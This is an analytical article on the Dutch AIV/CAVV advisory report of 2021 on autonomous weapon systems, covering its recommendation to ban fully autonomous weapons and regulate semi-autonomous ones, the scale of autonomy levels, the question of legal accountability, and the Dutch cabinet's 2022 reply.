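# The Dutch advisory report of 2021 on autonomous weapon systems

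## Why the Dutch government asked for a new report

*Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* is a report on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, wrote it for their government in December 2021. They advised the government to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and engage targets without human involvement. For semi-autonomous weapons, which have autonomous functions but which people can still control, they recommended both regulation and investment. The two bodies had also studied the subject six years earlier, but had not recommended a ban then.

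The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) independently advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) is the government's independent adviser on international law. Ministers usually request the advice, but parliament can too. AIV/CAVV's *Aanbieding Advies "Het leveren en financieren van 'niet-letale steun'"* (2020), for example, accompanied advice on non-lethal aid to armed groups abroad that the House of Representatives had requested. The advice is not binding, and the cabinet responds in a letter to parliament and adopts what it agrees with. It had adopted much of the earlier advice on autonomous weapons, and in June 2021 ministers still said their position was based largely on the advice from 2015.

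A joint committee drafted the new report. Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant general and AIV member, was its chair, and Larissa van den Herik, the law professor who chairs the CAVV, was vice-chair. The Dutch original, AIV/CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2021), lists six other members. Van den Herik, Bibi van Ginkel and Johan Lammers had also sat on the 2015 committee, so new membership alone does not explain the change in advice. The committee spoke to experts including officials from the defence and foreign ministries, staff of the military intelligence service and Daan Kayser of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that wants a treaty on these weapons.

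### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and the advisers' legal case turns on three of its rules.

- Distinction: an attacker must tell military targets from civilians. A gunner may fire at a tank, but not at the bus stuck behind it.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive next to the military gain. A commander may not bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof.
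- Precaution: an attacker must do what is feasible to spare civilians. A pilot who can bomb a bridge at night, when it is empty, should not do it at rush hour.

The English edition of the report, AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), traces these rules to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, which applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. No existing rule explicitly prohibits autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about whether a machine, or a person who relies on one, can comply with rules written for human judgment.

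Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the Netherlands, a committee known as the AIRCW carries out this review and advises the Minister of Defence. States need not disclose their findings, although the Netherlands publishes the AIRCW's recommendations. The cabinet conceded in 2021 that only a very limited number of states had set up a review procedure.

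The international talks take place in Geneva under the CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE, took over with a more formal mandate. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can hold up a text that all the others support. PAX's *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023) partly attributes the lack of progress to this rule and to Russia and the United States, which, according to PAX, had delayed or blocked concrete steps.

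In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 Guiding Principles, which the Dutch government (2022) described as the GGE's most tangible result. Several of them rest on the idea that lawful use requires a certain quality and extent of interaction between human and machine. They don't specify how much interaction is needed or when, and the advisers later judged them too vague to regulate with. Also in 2019, the parties gave the GGE until the end of 2021 to recommend a "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. That deadline coincided with the sixth of the CCW's five-yearly Review Conferences and set the timetable for the Dutch report.

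### The report of 2015

The Dutch government requested the first report in a letter of 7 April 2015, *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen*. The ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked five questions, including what to make of a call by Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons. The AIV adopted the report on 2 October and the CAVV on 12 October.

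AIV/CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after people have decided to deploy it, independently selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics, in an attack that nobody can then stop. The advisers related this definition to terms common at the time, in which the "loop" is the process of deciding on and attacking a target. With a human "in the loop", a person has chosen the target and the weapon only has to reach it, as with many guided munitions. With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses individual targets but a person supervises and can intervene. An example is the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, although the few seconds available may not be enough for anyone to intervene. Only weapons with a human "out of the loop", where intervention is no longer possible, met the advisers' definition. The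 Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over a set area for a set time and attacks enemy radars that match its programming, and its operator does not know in advance which radar it will hit.

The advisers did not regard the Harpy as beyond human control, because someone had decided what kind of target it would seek, where and for how long, and a commander had decided to launch it. They called this process the "wider loop" and modelled it on NATO's six-phase targeting procedure, which runs from setting objectives to assessing the results of an attack. On this view, autonomy moves the decisive human choice from the moment of firing to the earlier moment of deployment. This demands a lot of the commander, who must know how likely the sensors are to misread a scene and whether the software could allow an attack on the wrong target. If the weapon does not suit the situation, the commander must not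 use it, and is liable if they do.

The advisers defined meaningful human control as informed, conscious choices about the use of a weapon, based on adequate information about the target, the weapon and the setting. They used "fully autonomous" only for a weapon with no human even in the wider loop. No such weapon existed, and they thought it unlikely that any state would deliberately build one in the coming decades.

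The advisers did not ask for a ban or a moratorium because they expected autonomous weapons to stay under meaningful human control for at least ten years, and saw nothing unlawful or unethical in weapons under such control. They thought this standard could already be derived from existing law and military practice, so it needed no new rules. They also considered a moratorium impractical, because much of the technology has civilian uses and nobody could say which parts to forbid. Only five of the CCW's 121 members supported one. The advisers recommended an agreed definition, wider use of Article 36 reviews and an interpretive guide to existing law. Because their case depended so heavily on a forecast, they also told the government to re-examine the advice after five years.

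The cabinet replied on 4 March 2016 in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016). The ministers read the advice as support for existing policy. They accepted the definition and the concept of meaningful human control, and agreed that neither made new rules necessary. They rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, but thought a moratorium on them was not feasible. They promised to look at the advice again after five years.

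Members of parliament challenged the concept of the wider loop. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the House of Representatives' record of written questions and answers, Labour members asked whether it made the definition of control too broad. The Democrats '66 party (D66) cited PAX's objection that pre-programmed criteria can quickly go out of date in a changing battle, which can harm civilians. The Socialists asked whether there must always be human control at the moment of selection and attack. The cabinet said no, because the critical phase could in principle be autonomous if people exercised enough control before and after it. It added that very few scenarios would allow this lawfully with the technology of the day.

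That answer shows that the 2016 rejection of "fully autonomous" weapons ruled out little. A weapon that chose its own target and could not be recalled could still count as being under meaningful human control. The Netherlands was also cautious in its diplomacy, wanting a GGE with a mandate to hold discussions but not to negotiate restrictions.

### The pressure for an update

On 24 April 2019 Sven Koopmans, an MP for the governing liberal party VVD, and members of seven other parties proposed a motion on "new potential weapons of mass destruction". They asked the government to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty or other binding rules, as far-reaching and widely supported as possible, to control the production, spread and use of such weapons, and the House adopted the motion. The advisers later remarked that MPs had condemned autonomous weapons in the motion without making clear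 which kind.

In its September 2019 letter on carrying out the motion, the cabinet nevertheless opposed additional rules for new technologies drawn up "only" with possible future weapons in mind (quoted in Belhaj, 2021, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*). The cabinet held that existing law covered them and that extra rules could hinder useful developments. It repeated this position in a letter in October 2020, though it admitted that the context had changed in five years.

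By then the ministers had already sent their advisers a new request, dated 30 June 2020, with nine questions. They asked about international developments, concepts and agreements, military strategy, possible arms control initiatives, how much control governments still had over the technology, and the risk of terrorist groups using such weapons. The stated purpose was to help the government settle its position before the Review Conference. The committee organised the report around the themes the questions shared instead of answering them one by one. It also dropped the 2015 terms "in", "on" and "beyond" the loop, which the AIV/CAVV said had not helped international efforts to clarify concepts and rules.

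Salima Belhaj, an MP for D66, did not wait for the result. In a policy paper of May 2021 she credited the cabinet with embracing meaningful human control, then complained that it had never said concretely what the term required. She asked for six things:

1. a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and bans fully autonomous ones
2. Dutch pressure on other countries, above all in the EU, to write Article 36 into national law
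3. an explicit list of the steps in targeting that a human must perform
4. no Dutch money or support for developing fully autonomous weapons, at home or through the EU or NATO
5. equipment in every Dutch autonomous weapon to record data and send it to a database
6. attention to the use of autonomous weapons when the cabinet informs parliament about a planned military mission

The advisers later said that Belhaj's paper, like the Koopmans motion, did not clearly separate fully autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. This seems harsh, since Belhaj defined a fully autonomous weapon as one without meaningful human control and distinguished it from systems such as the Goalkeeper. Belhaj proposed to ban the first and regulate the second. The advisers recommended something close to this seven months later, under different labels.

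The cabinet answered in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) of 28 June that it would evaluate its position, and revise it where necessary, once it had the new advice. The letter also divided the states in Geneva into three groups. About thirty, including Austria and Pakistan, wanted a new ban on fully autonomous weapons. A few, such as Russia, thought existing law sufficient and wanted no further measures or talks. The Netherlands placed itself with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden in a large middle group that found existing law sufficient for the time being but wanted more guidance on how to interpret it. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in December 2021, however, Belhaj placed the United States with Russia in a small minority content with existing law.

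### Five days before Geneva

The report is dated 3 December 2021 and reached ministers on 8 December, five days before the start of the Sixth Review Conference, which ran from 13 to 17 December. Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat MP, had anticipated the tight timing and asked on 19 November whether the advisers could hurry. Defence Minister Henk Kamp replied on 10 December, two days after the advice arrived, that the Dutch contribution in Geneva would be based on the existing position (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

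Kamp's answers are the best record of that position. The cabinet rejected fully autonomous weapons and considered them "de facto" banned already, since nobody could use them in accordance with international law. It judged existing law sufficient for now. Boswijk had also asked about the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted new binding rules, and about opening formal negotiations. Kamp saw little point in pressing for new instruments while states still disagreed on core concepts such as meaningful human control. The cabinet would consider the Red Cross's call when it reviewed its position in light of the new advice.

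On the day the conference opened, HCSS's *VN buigt zich over zelfstandige wapensystemen* (2021), a news item from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, said in its headline that the Netherlands supported a ban. Kamp's answers from three days earlier support that only in the sense that the cabinet thought a ban already followed from existing law, and Kamp made no commitment in them to seek a new one.

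Also on 13 December, Kamp met two House committees in The Hague to debate Belhaj's paper, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021) records. There Van Wijngaarden asked the cabinet to take no new position on autonomous weapons until it had assessed the report (*Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s*, 2021). Officials from both ministries had spoken to the drafting committee and may have known for some time what it was likely to conclude, but nothing in Kamp's answers suggests that this changed the Dutch position in Geneva.

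The English edition, which foreign delegations could read, is dated 11 April 2022, almost four months after the conference closed. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) of 15 March, ministers asked for more time and promised the cabinet's reply by mid-April, but they did not send it until 17 June.

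## The case for banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

The advisers based their case for a ban on existing law. It has five steps:

1. The law requires an attacker to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. A machine cannot do this alone. Proportionality in particular means weighing military necessity against humanity, which depends on the situation and on ethical judgment as well as on legal rules.
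3. When a weapon is under meaningful human control, a person makes these judgments. Without such control, nobody does.
4. It is therefore already unlawful to use a weapon that lacks meaningful human control.
5. No treaty says this explicitly, so states should adopt one that does.

The AIV/CAVV therefore recommended (Recommendation 2) that the government actively pursue a ban, for example through an additional protocol to the CCW that prohibits both the development and the use of fully autonomous weapons. They also mentioned a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions as an option.

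The second step is a claim about technology, and the advisers were not quite consistent about how long it would remain true. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons are "not (yet)" able to apply the rules, and then that algorithms are unlikely to be able to in the future either. They also conceded that people get tired, hesitate and argue, and that in many situations machines decide faster and better. The ban therefore rests partly on a forecast, as did the 2015 decision not to ask for a ban. The Martens Clause might have been a firmer basis. It is a rule of customary law under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. The advisers thought the clause relevant to autonomous weapons, but did not base the ban on it.

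The argument also applies only to the use of these weapons. A ban on developing them goes further, although there is little reason to build a weapon that nobody may lawfully use.

The advisers wrote that the legal rules had not changed since 2015, when they already thought that fully autonomous weapons could not apply them. But more states and armed groups were now working on such technology, and more money was going into it, which made an unwritten prohibition look less adequate.

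The advisers were even stricter about force outside armed conflict, where human rights law permits lethal force only in exceptional cases, such as an armed robbery that endangers hostages. They wanted any such force to remain under human control. Using an autonomous weapon to kill a chosen person away from hostilities would almost always violate human rights.

### Why not a moratorium?

A moratorium would suspend the development or use of these weapons for a long period by political agreement. The advisers rejected it for much the same reasons as in 2015: too little support, no agreement on which weapons it should cover, and the civilian origin of much of the technology. They now counted 30 countries in favour. Six months earlier, the cabinet had counted about 30 in favour of a ban, so these may be mostly the same countries.

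The objections to a moratorium also apply to a ban, which needs support and an agreed definition too. The technology's civilian origin is a problem for any ban that covers development. The advisers could reply that a ban would only spell out what the law already requires, whereas a moratorium would be a new political commitment. That legal distinction is fair, but it doesn't make a ban easier to negotiate.

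### Degrees of autonomy and conditions for control

For the weapons they wanted to keep, the advisers needed a way to describe how much a machine does and how much is left to people. They adopted a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in a version that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini had developed further:

- Level I: a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- Level II: the weapon suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
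- Level III: the weapon selects targets, but a person must approve them before the attack.
- Level IV: the weapon selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override its choices or abort the attack.
- Level V: the weapon selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission, with no further human involvement.

The advisers equated level V with full autonomy and treated the other four levels as semi-autonomous. A level III system needs human permission to act, while a level IV system acts unless a human vetoes it. The advisers asked whether a veto is enough for meaningful human control, but gave no general answer.

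Recommendation 5 was to keep meaningful human control as the basis for regulating semi-autonomous weapons. The advisers admitted that the phrase alone is too vague to show whether a given weapon meets the standard. They therefore proposed criteria, drawn partly from work by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC):

- Target: extensive autonomy may be acceptable in a purely defensive system that stops incoming projectiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. It is harder to accept when the weapon uses lethal force against people.
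- Duration: the longer a weapon operates, the likelier it is that conditions change and civilians enter the area, so extensive autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time.
- Area: the same holds for space. The area must be limited and the targets clearly defined.
- Circumstances: many civilians nearby call for less autonomy. More is acceptable if the state keeps civilians out, or if no opponent is present to disrupt the system or its communications.
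- Human-machine interaction: users must understand what the weapon will do, and operators should be able to monitor it and intervene. Designers must make it switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area.

The advisers set no thresholds. It would make little sense to apply the same fixed limit of, say, one hour to an empty sea and a city, but without any limits, two states could apply the same criteria to the same weapon and reach different conclusions.

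They also spread control over a weapon's whole life, using a model made for them by the Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague. During development, engineers can design the controls so that operators understand the system and avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust its data too readily. During procurement, the state tests and certifies the weapon and carries out its Article 36 review. During deployment, commanders decide where and how to use it, and operators monitor it and override it where necessary. Politicians can also restrict a weapon's use, for example to the sea or to defence.

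No single person should bear all the responsibility, and the more autonomous the weapon, the earlier people should exercise control. This is close to the "wider loop" of 2015, extended back to the design stage. Early control can narrow what a weapon is able to do, but an engineer cannot know who will be standing next to the target years later, so somebody still has to judge the particular attack.

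The advisers considered the Guiding Principles too vague, so recommendation 3 was for the Netherlands to take a more active role in regulating the development, procurement and use of semi-autonomous weapons, possibly through the same CCW protocol. It would prepare its position in regular consultations with businesses, civil society and researchers. Recommendation 4 was to urge other states to write Article 36 reviews into national law, possibly with a duty to publish the results. Within the Netherlands, the advisers wanted a stronger AIRCW that would also coordinate consultations between government, businesses and scientific institutions.

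### Three weapons compared

The advisers did not place individual weapons on their scale. Applying its wording, and then the criteria, to three weapons they mention gives roughly this result:

| | Goalkeeper ship gun | Harpy anti-radar weapon | MQ-9 Reaper drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | IV | V | I, or II if software suggests targets |
| Target | Incoming missiles | Enemy radars | Whatever the crew selects, including people |
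| Duration | Seconds per attack | A set time | Long, but with a crew in control |
| Area | Around the ship | Set before launch | Wide |
| Circumstances | Often open sea | Depends on who is near the radar | Depends on the mission |
| Interaction | A supervisor can intervene, if there is time | None after launch | The crew can intervene at any time |

The Goalkeeper is formally at level IV, but it is close to level V when its supervisor has no time to intervene. It still does well on the criteria because it is defensive, fires at objects and often operates far from civilians. It would need tighter limits in a busy harbour.

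The Harpy has a well-defined target, radar, and operates for a limited time in a limited area. But according to the advisers' 2015 description, nobody can stop it after launch, so it fails the requirement that operators be able to intervene. A commander could justify using it over an empty border zone much more easily than near a town, where civilians may approach the radar after launch.

The Reaper is the least autonomous of the three. The advisers objected to people calling it a "killer robot", because its crew flies it remotely and keeps a high degree of control. Human control does not make a Reaper strike lawful. The crew can still mistake a wedding party for a group of fighters, and the criteria for limiting autonomy do little to prevent that.

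### Where full autonomy begins

The Harpy is also a problem for the proposed ban. By the scale's wording, it belongs at level V, which the advisers called fully autonomous and unlawful. Yet they listed it as semi-autonomous, using a definition from the French defence ministry's ethics committee. Under that definition, a semi-autonomous weapon cannot change its pre-programmed criteria, and cannot start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy meets the first condition, but meets the second only if launching it counts as human intervention. Elsewhere in the report, the advisers described it as a munition that autonomously detects and engages targets. Its manufacturer advertises it as an "Autonomous Weapon for All Weather", according to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021).

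The cause is that the advisers identified full autonomy in several ways, which do not pick out the same weapons:

- Absence of human control. The Harpy's status then depends on whether choosing its target type, area and time before launch is control enough.
- Self-learning. In their summary, the AIV/CAVV wrote of fully autonomous weapons that use machine learning to interpret rules, and that choose and attack targets with nobody involved or able to step in. A Harpy that follows fixed criteria is not fully autonomous in this sense.
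- Level V. The Harpy is fully autonomous.

The advisers also kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which closely resembles level V. Their views on such weapons seem to conflict. In 2015 they held that such a weapon could be under meaningful human control because a person had decided to deploy it, but in 2021 they held that level V meant no human control.

The advisers used "lethal autonomous weapon system" to mean a fully autonomous one, and added to the confusion by giving the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can recognise gestures of surrender, as a well-known example. The Dutch government pointed out in a footnote to its reply that the term does not necessarily have that meaning in the international debate.

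The choice of marker determines what the ban would cover. If self-learning is essential, the ban would affect few existing weapons or none, since the advisers wrote that current systems learn only to a limited degree. If level V is enough, the ban would cover the Harpy, which Azerbaijan had in its arsenal during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The cabinet recognised that too broad a definition could include the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence system, while too narrow a one could leave the ban without practical effect.

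On the most charitable reading, a weapon is fully autonomous if no person has set its type of target, area and duration, or if it can change these limits itself. That would explain why the Harpy is on the semi-autonomous list. It would also mean giving up level V as the dividing line, because people set the goals of a level V weapon.

The problem extends beyond the Dutch report. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) found that states and international organisations emphasise different aspects of the weapons in their official definitions, and so approach the legal and ethical problems differently. Sauer favours a binding obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a rule would depend less on sorting weapons into two classes, though states would still have to agree on what counts as control.

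### The dispute with the Red Cross

In May 2021 the ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also opposed any autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people. The advisers cited the first point with approval but rejected the second. They would allow semi-autonomous weapons under meaningful human control to kill combatants and others who take a direct part in hostilities, because in some scenarios the risk to civilians would be minimal. They ruled out using such weapons against anyone else, even a suspected war criminal.

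The ICRC's main objection is moral and applies even when the risk to civilians is low. UN News (2023) reported a joint appeal in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a line that should not be crossed. There is also a legal difficulty, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and recognising this is much harder than recognising a radar signal.

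The advisers and the ICRC disagree only about level IV, where a machine could select and shoot a soldier unless a supervisor stopped it, and about any weapon like the Harpy that someone might build to hunt people. At levels I to III a person chooses or approves each target, so the machine is not targeting anyone autonomously. At level V the advisers also wanted a ban, at least as their own scale defines that level. For the disputed cases the ICRC's rule is clearer, because it is usually easier to establish what a weapon is designed to attack than how much control someone has over it. But a weapon aimed at a radar or a tank can also kill the crew, and the ICRC would have to explain why this is so different from aiming at the crew.

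The ICRC has not softened its position since. In a second appeal, on 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing this moral red line, and called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions. According to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC still wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. In November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

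### Who answers for unlawful harm

Suppose an army launches a weapon like the Harpy against enemy radars. An undetected software error makes it dive on the radar of a civilian airport, killing two technicians. The advisers considered four parties who might be held accountable for such an attack.

The operator is the most visible person involved but may well be innocent. International criminal law generally requires intent, or at least awareness of the consequences, and the operator neither wanted nor expected to hit the airport. The advisers thought one could argue that the law already covers recklessness, where an operator foresees that civilians may be hit and accepts the risk. They also considered extending liability to negligence, which Dutch criminal law recognises for some offences but international criminal law does not. Neither would cover an operator who could not have foreseen the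 error, and the advisers thought it morally indefensible to punish such an operator.

A commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew subordinates were committing. They may also be liable for recklessly activating a weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably predict, or for not finding out enough about how it performs. A commander who checked and had sufficient safeguards in place is not criminally liable for an unforeseeable malfunction, although military law can still allow disciplinary measures.

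The developer could be an accessory if they intentionally or recklessly programmed the weapon to break the law. But developers work far from the battlefield, and a malfunction often has several causes, including operating conditions and other people's mistakes. Civil claims for a defective product are easier because they do not require intent, but they usually fail if nobody could have foreseen the defect.

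The advisers acknowledged that it is quite possible for everyone to have done their job properly and for no individual to be liable. This conclusion is less comfortable than the one in 2015, when the AIV/CAVV titled part of their accountability chapter "A shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap".

The state is easier to hold responsible, because nobody has to prove intent. It is responsible for violations of humanitarian law committed with its weapons. Even before any damage occurs, it can be responsible for failing to take proper care, for instance by not checking software it bought. It has more money than an individual to compensate victims, and more power to change how the armed forces buy and use weapons. In the airport case, however, a state that had tested the weapon thoroughly and taken every feasible precaution might argue that it had broken no obligation.

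The advisers therefore suggested that states consider strict liability, especially for technical defects and design flaws. A state would then have to pay for damage its weapon caused, even if it had not been careless or broken a rule. It would not have to pay for harm from an attack on a military target that fully complied with humanitarian law. Space law already contains this kind of liability, but the advisers recognised that extending it to autonomous weapons would require a new treaty. Their claim that regulation is mostly a matter of making existing rules more specific does not hold here, because states would be accepting a new and probably expensive obligation.

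## The case for investment and the cabinet's reply

Other states and armed groups were quickly acquiring semi-autonomous weapons, and the advisers saw this as a reason for the Netherlands both to invest in such weapons and to seek rules for them. They called this combination a two-track approach. They supported investment in the weapons "provided they are regulated", a condition that later proved difficult to apply.

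### Rivals, drones and fast missiles

Much of the AIV/CAVV's case was about spending. They put American investment in semi-autonomous weapons at 3.3 billion euros in 2010, and estimated that by 2021 the United States would spend 14 billion on a drone programme with 3,447 new unmanned systems for land, sea and air. China was investing about 3.7 billion euros in drone technology. Russia had less money but wanted a third of its combat power to be semi-autonomous by 2030. The advisers expected EU member states to buy at least 6.5 billion euros' worth of drone technology in 2021, but mostly separately and without a shared aim. France wanted more military applications, while Germany put regulation first.

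These figures show a race in drones more than a race in autonomy, because such totals include drones controlled by a crew as well as those that find their own targets. The two American figures also may not measure quite the same thing. The advisers thought that artificial intelligence was still hard to use in the field. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, a remotely controlled tank, struggled in difficult terrain far from its operators.

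The advisers' main battlefield example was the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia had small Russian-made reconnaissance drones, while Azerbaijan had armed Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions such as the Harpy. The Turkish drones found and destroyed Armenian defence installations, and the advisers thought these drones gave Azerbaijan a decisive advantage. They also described Turkey's low-cost models as ordinary drones with modern digital technology and weapons added. The war is therefore good evidence that an army needs drones and a defence against them, but weaker evidence that the drones need to choose their own targets.

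The need to stop fast missiles is a better argument for autonomy itself. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a ship that detects it 30 kilometres away has less than 20 seconds to stop it. The advisers wrote that people react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile, whereas an air defence system can respond in a split second. This use of autonomy is also the easiest to justify, because the target is a missile.

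The advisers also wanted more money for artificial intelligence, robotics, quantum computing and big data, including for offensive use. Their case for offensive use relied on more general advantages: autonomous weapons are often faster and more precise, and they keep soldiers out of danger. They conceded that states may use force more readily when their own soldiers run no risk. Meaningful human control does not solve that problem, which applies equally to a drone with a crew.

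The advisers also worried about falling behind and about technology leaking to rivals. No EU country can match American or Chinese budgets alone, but together they might. The Netherlands has technology worth stealing, above all in the chip industry, where ASML makes production machines and NXP makes chips. Dutch security services warned in 2021 that China was gathering knowledge in the country by both legal and illegal means. The advisers concluded that the Netherlands should develop weapons with its allies and keep sensitive technology away from its rivals, but did not say how much it should spend.

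### What the advisers recommended

Recommendation 1 was to pay more political, diplomatic, technical and financial attention to autonomous weapons. This is hard to disagree with, but so general that it is also hard to check whether the cabinet has followed it.

In Recommendation 6, the core of the investment track, the advisers wanted the Netherlands to develop and produce semi-autonomous weapons with EU partners, the United States, the United Kingdom and other NATO allies, as long as meaningful human control was properly arranged. They also wanted these countries to coordinate their export controls, which determine what technology may leave a country, and their investment screening, which lets a government examine foreign investors who want to buy into sensitive companies. Both matter because much of the technology is dual-use, with civilian and military applications. Without coordination,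 a buyer whom one country turns away can try another.

Recommendation 7 was to encourage NATO allies to agree on standards so that, for example, a Dutch drone can pass a target's position to a German artillery unit. The advisers also wanted NATO to work on norms for responsible use, but NATO has no legislative power, so its members would have to adopt any norms themselves.

Recommendation 8 was to base Dutch policy on explainable AI, meaning AI whose users can understand how it arrived at a result. If the software marks a lorry as a missile launcher, for example, the operator should be able to find out whether it relied on the launch tubes or only on the lorry's length. The advisers wanted the models and data to be explainable "at all times", and soldiers to be trained in working with them. This is a strict requirement, since many image-recognition systems are neural networks, whose results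 even their developers often find hard to explain. An explanation is also of little use to an operator who has only two seconds to read it. The advisers did not discuss what to do if the more accurate of two systems is also the harder one to explain.

Recommendation 9, on agreements with businesses and scientific institutions, is more practical. When the state buys a weapon, it should assess what the developer has done to help operators understand the system and stop them from trusting it too readily. It should also write requirements for such measures into the development contract, where it has leverage as the customer.

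Finally, in recommendation 10, the advisers proposed requesting an update of the advice "in good time" and checking then whether the promised international regulation was materialising. They did not specify a period for the update, although in 2015 they had set one of five years.

### The cabinet's ten verdicts

Kamp had told MPs in December 2021 that the cabinet formally had three months to reply and that he intended to be quicker. A new cabinet took office in January, and its foreign and defence ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, signed the Dutch government's reply on 17 June 2022. They went through the recommendations one by one:

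| | Recommendation | Verdict | Main promise or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay more attention to the subject | Accepted | Continued research and experiments |
| 2 | Seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted in full | The definition must not catch existing air defences |
| 3 | Help develop rules for semi-autonomous weapons | Accepted | Answered together with 5 |
| 4 | Urge states to carry out Article 36 reviews | Accepted in part | No compulsory full publication, no coordinating role for the AIRCW |
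| 5 | Keep meaningful human control as the basis for rules | Accepted | No specific definition for now |
| 6 | Develop weapons and control technology with allies | Largely accepted | No complete dependence on any ally |
| 7 | Promote NATO standards | Supported, without a formal verdict | A stronger Dutch push for them |
| 8 | Make explainable AI the basis of policy | Embraced | Design guidelines and audits of algorithms |
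| 9 | Make agreements with industry and science | Endorsed | Work on a verification and accreditation system |
| 10 | Have the advice updated | Accepted | A request at "a next key moment" |

The second verdict changed Dutch policy most. In December, Kamp had predicted that the new position would refine the old one, and had told MPs that a treaty was not achievable for the time being. The cabinet still believed that existing law ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but it would now work to have states say so explicitly, for example in a protocol to the CCW.

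On recommendation 5, the ministers agreed that meaningful human control is about human judgment in the use of a weapon, and called the advisers' criteria good starting points for regulation. But they did not adopt a definition. They argued that the necessary degree of control depends on the situation, since stopping a missile over the open sea is different from a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. It does, but a definition can allow for such differences. The law on proportionality, for example, states what a commander must weigh without setting a fixed number of civilian deaths. The advisers had offered a similarly general formula, based on whether the people in charge understand enough to judge if an attack is lawful. By leaving the question open, the cabinet kept room to negotiate with states that prefer other terms. It also left largely unanswered Belhaj's old complaint that ministers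 never said concretely what control required.

The cabinet accepted recommendation 4 in part, with several small disagreements. The ministers said that the Netherlands already encouraged other states to set up review procedures, but that each state should be free to decide whether to do so by law. They opposed compulsory full publication because it could reveal state or commercial secrets. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a compulsory summary with the sensitive parts left out, which is close to what the Netherlands does voluntarily. They also refused to let the AIRCW coordinate talks between government, businesses and scientific institutions, since that would blur its main task of legal review. The cabinet had the better argument on this point, because a committee that has to judge a company's weapon should probably not also organise the company's meetings with the government.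 The ministers did promise to explore giving the AIRCW a basis in statute.

The cabinet made a similar promise about the advisers' suggestion of strict liability for states. It pointed to a study of liability by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, which the Netherlands was helping to fund. It said it would explore the options further and include the subject in the Dutch contribution to the international talks. It did not commit to supporting strict liability, and it set no deadline, as with its promises about the AIRCW and the update.

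The ministers called semi-autonomous weapons indispensable to a technologically advanced military but did not give a budget for them. Instead they listed research programmes, work with NATO's science organisation, and the European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military projects. They acknowledged that parts of recommendation 6 were already policy, and most of the advice on investment seems to have confirmed existing policy. A year earlier, the cabinet had already written in its reply to Belhaj that it was relevant to increase both knowledge and availability of autonomous systems (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

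The advisers had mostly treated cooperation as a remedy for the Netherlands' small size, but the cabinet also saw a risk in it. It did not want the country to depend entirely on another power for certain technologies, "even if that is an ally", and reserved the right to make different choices to protect Dutch sovereignty.

### A ban that spares the Goalkeeper

After accepting the ban, the cabinet had to consider what it should cover. The definition had to exclude the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which the Netherlands relies on and which must react faster than people can, but still be broad enough to have a practical effect.

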